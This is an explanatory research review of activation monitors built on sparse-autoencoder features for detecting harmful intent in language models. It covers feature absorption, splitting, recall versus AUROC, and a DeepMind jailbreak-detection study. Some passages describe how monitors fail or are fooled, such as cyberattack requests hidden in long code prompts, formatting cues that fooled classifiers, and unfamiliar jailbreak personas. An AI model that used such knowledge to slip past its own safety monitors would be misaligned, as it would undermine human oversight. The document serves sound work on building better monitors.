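# Do safety monitors built on single sparse features miss harmful concepts that are spread over many?

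## How activation monitors work and how a concept can be spread out

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is usually several thousand numbers long. An activation monitor is a classifier that takes activations as input and flags a text, or the model itself, as harmful or deceptive. It can be used alongside or instead of monitoring the model's input and output text.

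Activation monitors are attractive because they add almost no computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes, which are small classifiers on activations, matched medium-sized language models at spotting risky conversations with about a millionth of the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google now runs on Gemini to catch users seeking help with cyberattacks.

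Monitors differ in how much of the activation they use. The narrowest kind uses one feature, a single direction with a readable label such as "dangerous pathogens", and raises an alarm when that feature fires. The broadest kind uses the whole vector, including interactions between its components. A narrow monitor is easier to understand, but it may miss a great deal if the model's representation of harmful intent is spread over many features.

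### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation seldom mean much, because each of them responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the activation in more meaningful units. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate copy $\hat{x}$:

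$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the strength of one feature on this token, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

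The first term grows as the copy gets worse. The second is the sparsity term. Every active feature adds to it, so the network learns to describe each token with a few features out of a large dictionary. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ also need a fixed length. Otherwise, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the network could shrink all the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without switching any features off. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths. The smallest dictionary used in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) has about 65,000 features.

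This loss has no term for harm or deception, and training uses no labels, so features are named afterward. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number the network computes, from a concept, which is a quality that a text has or lacks. They describe the usual way of matching the two, in which a language model receives texts on which the feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, then proposes what the strong ones share. This evidence is one-sided for a safety monitor, because a label can correctly describe every text that activates the feature while the feature stays at zero on most texts that fit the label.

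### Four monitors

The monitors under comparison compute the following scores on a single token.

| Monitor | Score | What the labelled examples have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature alarm | $z_j$ | which feature to watch, and the threshold |
| k-sparse probe | $\sum_{j \in S} w_j z_j + b$, with $k$ features in $S$ | which $k$ features, and their weights |
| Dense linear probe | $w \cdot x + b$ | one weight for every number in the activation |
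| Nonlinear probe | for example $a \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax) + b$ | usually many more weights |

Before k-sparse probes were used with SAEs, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defined them as linear classifiers with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients and applied them to a model's ordinary neurons. Finding the best $k$ features exactly is computationally intractable in general, so researchers mostly use shortcuts, such as ranking features by how much their average strength differs between harmful and harmless texts and then fitting a classifier on the top $k$.

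With the ReLU encoder above, $z_j$ exceeds a positive threshold exactly when a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ exceeds some other threshold. On a single token, a single-feature alarm is therefore a linear classifier on the activation, like the dense linear probe in the table, except that its direction comes from SAE training instead of labelled examples. This means the best possible dense linear probe can never do worse than the best single feature on the same data. Peng and colleagues add that the SAE's copy of an activation holds less information than the original because the features fail to reproduce part of it, which is called reconstruction error. If single features have an advantage, it must come from needing fewer labels or staying more accurate on unfamiliar data.

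Texts have many tokens, so a monitor also needs a rule for combining the token scores into one. It can take the mean, the maximum, the score at the last token, or an average with learned weights (an attention probe). The choice of rule can matter as much as the classifier.

### Thresholds, recall and AUROC

For any monitor, someone has to choose a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Recall is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. Careful comparisons therefore fix the false-positive rate, often at 1%, and report recall at that rate.

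AUROC avoids choosing a threshold at all. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

AUROC is 0.5 for chance ranking and 1.0 for perfect ranking. It gives equal weight to every pair of harmful and harmless cases, including pairs whose harmless case scores too low for any sensible threshold to flag. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that score above a threshold that only 1% of harmless cases exceed. If harmful and harmless scores form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.91 corresponds to a recall of only about 33% at that rate. Real probes show a similar gap. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 on their test sets, but their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The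 best language-model monitor in the same comparison caught 55%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found the same gap on the same benchmark. A monitor that combined activations with the words of the text reached an AUROC of 0.957, but caught only 64% of cases at a threshold meant to allow at most 5% false alarms. Some of that shortfall arose because Gao had only 69 harmless examples for setting the threshold, so it had to be set high to meet the statistical guarantee. The monitor flagged only 0.7% of harmless test cases. Guaranteeing a 5% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless examples, and by the same formula a 1% limit requires 299. AUROC and recall can also move in opposite directions. In an exploratory experiment by Gao, a change in training lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised recall from 78% to 81% with the false-alarm limit set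 at 10%.

Developers care about a monitor's performance at low false-alarm rates because attacks are rare compared with ordinary use. When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds, they weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate on attacks.

### Different features for different cases

"Distributed" covers several situations that need different fixes. In the simplest, several features each cover some of a concept's cases, and no single feature covers them all. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling. They trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and studied how the features represented concepts that vary continuously. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the final digit, each firing on one year in ten, and others for the decade. A monitor for any mention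 of a year would miss most years if it used only one of those features. The study mapped concepts such as years, colours and temperature, so applying its results to harmful intent is an analogy. Feature splitting and feature absorption, in which specific features fire in place of a general one on some cases, have a similar effect, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) links both to the sparsity penalty.

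An invented example gives the arithmetic. Suppose ten features each fire on 12% of harmful prompts and on 0.2% of harmless ones, independently of one another. An alarm on one feature catches 12%. An alarm that goes off when any of the ten fires catches

$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^{10} \approx 72\%$$

and its false-positive rate is $1 - (1 - 0.002)^{10}$, or about 2%. So recall has gone up sixfold and false alarms tenfold. In a million prompts of which a thousand are harmful, the single alarm produces 120 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones, while the ten together produce about 720 true and 19,800 false. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. Someone with a strict 1% budget could still watch five of the features and catch about 47%.

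These figures assume that the features fire independently. If all ten features fire on the same harmful prompts, ten alarms catch the same 12% as one. If they fire on different prompts, as features that have split a concept tend to, together they can catch nearly all the harmful prompts. The combined false-alarm rate can likewise range from 0.2% to 2%, depending on overlap. Gao applies the same formula to repeated checks within one task, where a 5% false-positive rate per check grows to 40% over ten independent checks.

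### Weak evidence in many features

A concept can also shift many features slightly, with no single feature deciding any case. In a second invented example, twenty-five independent features have strengths that follow bell curves of equal width, each centred 0.6 standard deviations higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. One feature alone has an AUROC of about 0.66 and catches only about 4% of harmful prompts at 1% false alarms. Adding all twenty-five together widens the gap between the two groups' averages to 25 × 0.6 = 15, but the random spread of the sum grows only to √25 = 5, so the groups are three standard deviations apart. AUROC rises to about 0.98 and recall at 1% false alarms to about 75%.

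Correlation between features makes detection worse here too. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the spread of the sum is about 12 instead of 5, AUROC falls to 0.81, and recall falls to about 14%. Adding more features of the same sort would not raise recall much past 16%, because they all share the same noise. If another direction in the activation contains the shared noise but not the concept, a trained probe can subtract the noise by giving that direction a negative weight, which a plain sum cannot do.

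*AlignSAE* (2025) measured how a concept's average activity divides among the features of an ordinary SAE and found it spread over hundreds to thousands of them, with almost none of the total in the top one. This measure overstates the spread that matters for detection, because it counts every feature that is active when the concept is present, including those equally active when it is absent. Assogba and colleagues, who adjusted features to make models resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), often needed tens to hundreds of features for a robust effect. But changing a model's behaviour may well take more features than detecting something in it.

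### Scattered over tokens, or visible only in combination

Evidence of a concept can be spread over many tokens as well as many features. An ordinary SAE describes one token at a time, but some properties belong to a whole reply. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a model that answered a number puzzle wrongly. The strongest per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic. When they trained an SAE on activations averaged over whole replies, the strongest feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

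Averaging scores across a prompt can also cause misses. When Kramár and colleagues hid short cyberattack requests in very long prompts full of code, a linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of them. Using the peak of a running average instead cut misses to under 2% but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to almost 14%. The probe they selected for further work, which used the highest learned weighted average over windows of ten tokens, missed 3% and falsely flagged 1.2%.

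The last possibility is that directions are informative only in combination. In a hypothetical example, one direction encodes whether the model represents a statement as true, and a second encodes whether the model asserts it. A lie is a mismatch between the two. If all four combinations are equally common, each direction has an AUROC of 0.5 for lying, and so does every weighted sum of the two, but their product separates lies from honest statements perfectly. A linear probe on these two directions therefore fails however much data it gets, and only a nonlinear probe can help.

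### The case for a single feature

Advocates of building an alarm on one feature give three reasons, the plainest being that people can interpret it. An auditor can read the texts that activate the feature and judge whether the alarm responds to the right thing, which is hard to do with several thousand weights. Der and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, identify features active in them, and can then use those features as probes on other transcripts. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues built a small decision tree for bioweapons requests from three features. The tree was easy to understand, but their decision trees performed worse than ordinary linear classifiers. *GAVEL* (2026) makes a similar case for safety rules that combine named elements of model behaviour, which organisations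 could audit and share.

A single feature also needs few labels. Learning the dictionary takes the most resources but uses unlabelled text, and a handful of examples may be enough to pick a feature and set a threshold. This should matter most for behaviour like deception, where confirmed examples are scarce. There is little evidence for this advantage. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) mentions one favourable result with scarce labelled data, in which switching off SAE features stopped a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) better than the baselines did. That result again concerns controlling an output, and the concept is very simple.

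The most ambitious argument for monitors built on a few sparse features is that they should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in training data. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their classifier treated academic formatting instructions, such as a word count and italic headings, as a sign of harmlessness, because the two happened to occur together in their synthetic training prompts. Adding such instructions to harmful prompts then fooled both the feature-based classifier and the one trained on raw activations. A dense probe has thousands of weights that can fit coincidences like this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reasoned that a monitor limited to one or a few features would have room only for the concepts that matter, and so should transfer better to new kinds of data. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of basic concepts,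 such as danger or violence, and that the SAE represents each of these with a single feature or a small cluster of features. They later became less sure of the argument.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind team's work, thought it had been weak from the start. Marks argued that the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts is not really about SAEs, and that even with a flawless dictionary, sparse probes might not do much better than dense ones. Marks preferred a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones the classifier may use. This objection seems right but limited, because the team's reasoning still implies a testable prediction that sparse monitors should lose less performance than dense probes when the test data differ from the training data.

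## Why one feature misses examples of its own concept

It is hard to find out why a feature for harmful requests stays at zero on a harmful prompt, because people disagree about which prompts are harmful and nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses. Researchers have therefore studied misses on concepts with indisputable answers, such as the first letter of a word, and on artificial activations built from known features. They measure something close to sensitivity, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) defines as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it.

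### Words that start with S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, for the first letter of a word and took the activation at the word's token. For each letter, they trained a dense linear probe and compared it with the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. The SAEs came from Google's public Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. None of the SAEs matched the probes on F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct.

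One SAE had a feature, number 6510, that looked like a detector for words starting with S and had an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A different feature, number 1085, fired on "short" and its variants. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the S probe's direction as 6510's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal. To check that the model used this signal, Chanin and colleagues ablated features, setting them to zero and observing the model's answer. Ablating 1085 had by far the largest effect, but the effect was no longer significant once they had removed the S component from its direction. The first-letter information had moved into a feature that anyone would label "short". They named this effect feature absorption.

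Feature splitting is easier to spot than absorption. In another SAE, the letter L had one feature for lowercase words and one for uppercase words. To find such splits, the researchers trained k-sparse probes on increasing numbers of features, from one to fifteen, and counted a split whenever an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second feature raised F1 sharply for L but hardly changed it for N. Someone building a harm monitor could run the same check on labelled prompts. Split features also usually have labels that show they belong together, or at least show what a feature misses, as with a "living room" feature that works only in English. Absorption is harder to notice because nobody looking for S words would think to search for "short".

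Measuring absorption starts from the words that the dense probe gets right but on which none of the letter's split features fires. For each of these words, the researchers used ablation to find the feature that mattered most to the spelling. They counted the word as absorbed if that feature pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect clearly exceeded the runner-up's. Then

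$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the dense probe gets right}}$$

This absorption rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out words that several features absorb together and words on which the main feature fires weakly. Every SAE tested showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features per token. Letter features tended to have higher recall but lower precision in SAEs with more active features. So a denser SAE may reduce misses, but it will tend to produce more false alarms.

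*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* repeated the letter task on 36 other SAEs for the same model. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 features, of which 20 to 40 were active per token, the absorption rate was 22–32%. In TopK SAEs with at least 160 active features, it was 2.4% or less. In ReLU SAEs it never exceeded 7.8%, but in the sparsest of these, the letter features fired on only 9–70% of the letter's words, and no other feature took over the rest. Across the SAEs, the absorption rate was almost uncorrelated with the overall share of words missed (r = 0.15), so a low absorption rate does not mean that a feature catches most of its concept.

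The same study found that the absorbing features were mostly features for specific words or word stems, and each accounted for about 1% of the main feature's misses. Adding the next two or three features to an alarm would therefore recover few of the misses. In TopK SAEs, though, the main feature usually had a positive score on the missed words and was dropped because K other features scored higher. Using the score from before this cut would be an easy fix to try, though it would somewhat reduce precision.

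### Why training rewards absorption

The SAE's sparsity term is enough to produce absorption whenever a specific concept always implies a general one. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation is $f_1 + f_2$ on the word "short" and $f_1$ on other S words. Chanin and colleagues consider SAEs that fold a fraction $\delta$ of the general direction into the specific feature:

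| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Specific feature | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

On other S words, the general feature has strength 1 and the specific one 0, so the copy is $f_1$, which is exact. On "short", the strengths are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the copy is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is exact too, whatever the value of $\delta$. Reconstruction error therefore gives training no reason to prefer one value over another. The sparsity term does. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of "short" and $p_{10}$ the probability of any other S word, the expected sum of strengths is

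$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. At $\delta = 1$ the general feature is completely silent on "short". If the general concept is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, the sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

This proof lets the specific feature's decoder direction grow longer, but in most SAEs its length is fixed at 1. The specific feature then has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate, so the total strength on "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1, which still lowers the penalty. TopK SAEs have no penalty on strengths, but absorption frees one of the K places for another feature, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in those SAEs too.

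They also trained tiny SAEs on four planted features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution, in which the general feature doesn't fire if the specific concept is present. In less regular versions of the experiment, the general feature often fired weakly instead. With some variation in the general concept's strength, its feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when the specific concept was also present, and didn't fire at all if the general concept was a quarter weaker than usual. When the specific concept came with the general one only 95% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67. A monitor would catch many of these partial cases only if its threshold were low.

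The saving is proportional to $p_{11}$, so the incentive for absorption should be greatest for specific concepts that are common in the SAE's training text. For example, a "methamphetamine" feature might carry part of the "dangerous request" direction, so that the general feature activates only weakly on requests for methamphetamine recipes. But many news and medical texts mention the drug harmlessly, so mentioning it implies a dangerous request much less reliably than the word "short" implies a first letter of S. Partial absorption therefore seems more likely than the general feature not activating at all.

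### Signals with little variance

An SAE can also lose a concept altogether. Squared error takes no account of what the lost part was useful for. Suppose an activation has two independent directions and the SAE has room for only one of them. The first reflects a text's formatting, has a variance of 4, and is unrelated to harm. Along the second, harmless texts centre on 0 and harmful texts on 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one text in a thousand is harmful. The second direction is an excellent detector, with an AUROC of 0.9998 and a recall of 99.6% at 1% false positives. Its variance is

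$$0.2^2 + 0.001 \times 0.999 \times 1^2 \approx 0.041$$

Dropping the harm direction adds 0.041 to the reconstruction error, while dropping the formatting direction adds 4. An SAE that keeps the formatting direction and drops the harm direction explains 99% of the variance but detects harm no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Only 0.001 of the 0.041 comes from the difference between harmful and harmless texts, so dropping the harm direction adds less error when harmful texts are rarer.

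The example depends on forcing a choice between the two directions. A real SAE has thousands of features and can have one for a rare concept, which adds nothing to the sparsity term on texts where it is off. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) shows that squared error ranks directions strictly by variance when activations are compressed to a fixed number of dimensions, but that sparsity can change the order. The proven result for sparse codes is weaker. Two reconstructions of the same activations can have equal squared error and equal sparsity, yet each preserves a linear classifier that the other damages. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor's signal survived. Deshpande also trained SAEs with an extra term that rewards preserving linear classifiers. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the damage by about 11% without worsening reconstruction. In a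 single comparison on another model, Pythia, probes limited to a few features did not improve, so a signal that survives in the reconstruction may not get its own feature.

Reconstruction scores can be misleading. Many language models have a few extremely large activation values, which can make a single direction account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. They then trained SAEs with the dominant direction removed and added it back afterward. This cut the error outside that direction by about a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Their results don't show whether the unexplained variance contains information about harm, which the DeepMind team measured separately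 for harmful intent.

### Planted features

An SAE feature may miss examples of a concept because the model doesn't represent that concept as a single direction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes this possibility by generating artificial activations from 16,384 features, each a single direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of about 34 features on average. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its general one.

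They trained five kinds of SAE, matched each SAE feature to the planted feature it most resembled, and tested how well it detected that planted feature. The best kind reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Dense linear probes on the same activations reached 0.974, with mean recall of 0.968 and mean precision of 0.980. As with letters, SAEs with more active features had higher recall and lower precision.

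The comparison favours the probes in some ways. They learned from labels, and their average covers only the 4,096 most frequent planted features. An SAE feature counted as firing at any strength above zero, with no tuned threshold. Each SAE also had only 4,096 features, a quarter of the number planted, and an SAE that is too small tends to mix several concepts in one feature. This size was deliberate, because real models presumably contain more concepts than any SAE has features. The gap is still informative, because someone with enough labelled data to train a probe faces roughly this choice between a probe and an SAE feature. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how much correlation or hierarchy would be realistic, so the size of the gap is not a forecast for real models.

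### Concepts that need several directions

Some concepts vary in more than one dimension. In several language models the days of the week lie roughly on a ring, which takes at least two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove how badly single directions can cope with this. Take a concept that fills part of a $d$-dimensional space at a distance $t$ from the origin, and suppose the SAE may use at most $k$ directions at a time to copy it, where $k < d$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the number of directions in the dictionary must be at least

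$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. On a full ring ($d = 2$) with one direction active at a time, an error of 10% takes 16 directions and an error of 5% takes 32, even if directions can have negative strengths. If two directions can be active together, two are enough for a perfect copy. The bound therefore matters only when the SAE has fewer places to spare for the concept than the concept has dimensions. Real SAEs have dozens of active features per token, but all the other concepts in the text compete for them.

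Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the standard penalty favours extra directions even when the SAE already has enough. For example, take a point on the ring midway between two perpendicular directions, at distance 1 from the centre. Reproducing it exactly with those two directions takes a strength of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, while a dedicated feature pointing straight at it needs only 1. The proof assumes that the concept's values are spread evenly in all directions, that the penalty is not too large, and that the encoder finds the best possible strengths. It applies to the penalty on strengths, not to TopK, and it does not establish that training will reach the fragmented solution. If training does reach it, the features tile the ring, much as other SAEs' features tiled the calendar years.

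A different geometric problem arises when harmless cases surround the harmful ones. A ReLU feature has a single flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept exactly only if that boundary can separate every example from everything else. *A Geometric View* studied a concept surrounded by others in artificial two-dimensional data. The best single ReLU feature had an F1 of 0.41, and requiring seven features to fire together raised it to 0.89.

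### A concept left out of training

SAE training text may contain few or no examples of a new kind of misuse. The same study simulated this with images. It trained SAEs on a vision model's embeddings of photographs from ten classes, including the tench, a fish. With tench photographs in the training data, a single TopK feature detected them with an F1 of 0.98. Without them, the best combination of features reached 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The features learned from other classes rarely raised false alarms (precision stayed at 0.94), but they missed 39% of the tench photographs (recall was 0.61).

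The embeddings still contained the signal, since a linear classifier separated tench from the other classes almost perfectly on the data used to fit it. Tench was the easiest class to separate, though, so a subtler concept might be harder. The combinations required every chosen feature to fire, so adding features could never raise recall, and a weighted sum might have recovered more examples. Finding the combination also took labelled tench photographs, so a developer with no examples of a new attack could not use this method to choose features in advance.

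### How far this carries over to harm

First letters are a severe test for absorption because every occurrence of "short" starts with S, and SAEs have a great many features for particular words. Harm depends on context, so a particular word implies it less strongly. A monitor also reads whole texts and can flag one if the feature fires on any token, although a feature that absorbs the topic of a request may well be active throughout it.

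Absorption also occurs outside spelling. Dalili and Mahdavi looked for it in ten families of ordinary concepts, including countries, animals and colours, using natural text. In three kinds of SAE trained on GPT-2, features other than the family's main ones supplied on average 46–55% of the family's representation. These families are closer than the alphabet to a category like "dangerous chemicals", but the task is still recognising words. For harm, these experiments support the claim that the mechanisms are real, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how many harmful prompts a given feature will miss.

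Feature labels can also be wrong, which is easy to see with letters. In *A Geometric View*, the feature that best covered the letter B also fired on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". A language model's short rule describing the feature scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the full vocabulary. The feature seemed to respond to something like "the letter near the start". Since a label can be this wrong about a letter, a label such as "malicious intent" is worth testing on a large and varied set of prompts before anyone relies on it.

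### What newer SAEs repair

The best SAE in *SynthSAEBench* was a Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries at once. The first few features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so does each larger set that includes them, up to the full dictionary. A small set has too few features to give "short" its own, so its "starts with S" feature has to fire on "short" too. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for this benefit, but has to make the extra assumption that the earliest feature aligns with the general concept.

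The evidence on real models is mixed. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on a standard benchmark with Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs, though faults remained. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that Google has adopted the method for Gemma Scope 2, its SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. But in Dalili and Mahdavi's experiments on GPT-2, the Matryoshka SAE did no better on letters than an ordinary TopK variant. In 21.4% of cases, the TopK variant's main letter features did not activate and another feature activated instead.

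Dalili and Mahdavi's own design lowered that figure to 8.7%. It replaces single directions with groups of six and limits the number of active groups, so using several directions within a group doesn't count extra toward the limit. A group selected for detecting a family, such as weekdays, also identified the particular member 86% of the time, against 69% for the best ordinary SAE with up to six features. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and predicting activity from written descriptions was less accurate for groups (83%) than for single features (86–88%). An alarm built on such a group has to use either the group's overall strength or all six of its numbers, which makes it a small subspace monitor.

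## Harmful intent under jailbreaks: one feature, twenty features, dense probes

Harmful intent is much harder to define than a word's first letter. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well single features, small groups of features and dense probes detect harmful intent in jailbreaks that were not in the monitors' training data. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, even if the model complied, so a monitor that only predicted refusals would miss successful jailbreaks.

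### The DeepMind experiment

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public set of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks. They also placed dangerous-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so that a monitor could not succeed just by detecting alarming words.

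The out-of-distribution test used different prompt sources and wrappers. The prompts came from AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), a benchmark of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset.

| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | two role-play scripts, a "cocky genius" persona, an adversarial suffix | an "evil confidant" persona, a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
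| Harmless tasks | count the words, ignore one instruction in a list | repeat the text in capitals, find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

When jailbreaks differed in strength, Smith and colleagues trained on the weaker ones, which made the test harder. All the monitors read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They used either the maximum value across the prompt's tokens or the value at the token that ends the user's message. The maximum worked only slightly better, and the researchers suspect this is because the model already gathers information about harm at the end-of-message token.

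The dense linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The best single feature did much worse and failed to fit even the training set, so unfamiliar jailbreaks cannot be the main reason it failed. A poor choice of feature cannot be the main reason either, because the researchers used the labels to find the best one. A feature chosen by reading its description could at most have matched it on the same data.

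Adding features helped a great deal. Smith and colleagues tried k-sparse probes with 2 to 50 features. In their detailed results, they report that probes with five or more features generally leave only a small gap to the dense probe, but in their summary they report that it takes about 20 to fit the training set. These figures are compatible if the first five features account for most of the improvement. Choosing features by their average difference between harmful and harmless prompts gave similar results to choosing them with a penalised regression, so the selection method probably matters little.

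On the out-of-distribution test, the k-sparse probes lost accuracy while the dense probe lost almost none, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team also suspected that its SAEs had been trained on the wrong kind of text. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe. The best single feature improved considerably and in some cases came close to the dense probe even on the out-of-distribution test. Retraining from scratch on conversations was no better than fine-tuning. Adding the harmful prompts from the probe's training data to the fine-tuning mix made no significant difference, although the results were noisy. Those prompts should have helped if the SAEs had failed only because they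 were trained on too few harmful requests.

### Lost signal or split signal

A weak single feature can mean that the SAE lost the signal or that it divided the signal among many features. To tell these apart, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's copy of each activation, $\hat{x}$. If $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, such a probe computes

$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = \sum_j (w \cdot d_j)\, z_j + w \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} + b$$

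This sum includes every active feature, so the probe can collect a signal that the SAE has scattered over hundreds of them. It has no access to the reconstruction error. A probe on the copy that matches a probe on the original activation shows that the signal survived somewhere in the features. The team reports how far the probe on the copy fell short:

| SAE | Training | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
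|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The losses on familiar data are negligible, so the features together contain nearly everything a linear probe needs to classify the training prompts. No single feature can classify these prompts because the evidence is spread over several.

The loss outside the training distribution is larger than it looks. If these figures are differences in AUROC, the measure the team uses for the dense probe, the original SAEs lower it from 0.999 to about 0.951. If we pair each harmful example with each harmless one, the share of pairs in which the harmless example scores higher rises from about one in a thousand to one in twenty. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, recall at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from about 98% to 51%.

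Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. That is plausible, but the test can't establish it for unfamiliar prompts, because the probe learned its weights on the training prompts. It may have learned a direction that works on those prompts but fails on new jailbreaks, even though the copy also contained a better one. Training another probe on copies of the out-of-distribution prompts would help settle this. A high score on held-out prompts of the same kind would mean the signal had survived.

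Fine-tuning probably helped mostly by gathering the signal into fewer features, and to a lesser extent by preserving more of it. In the table, it reduced the out-of-distribution loss by only about a fifth but made the best single feature considerably better.

### Four explanations and an objection

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the SAE probes' poor generalisation and suspect that several apply at once. One is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, so even a perfect SAE would need many features to express it. It may also depend on the labellers' values. The team found this hard to reconcile with the dense probe's success on new datasets, since one labeller's idiosyncrasies should not carry over to data labelled by someone else. But a dense probe can add up hundreds of weak cues, so it could detect harmful intent easily even if the concept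 is complicated.

Alternatively, harmful intent may be simple, but the SAE may represent its components badly, for instance because of absorption. The improvement from fine-tuning supports this explanation by showing that a different dictionary for the same model can contain a better single feature.

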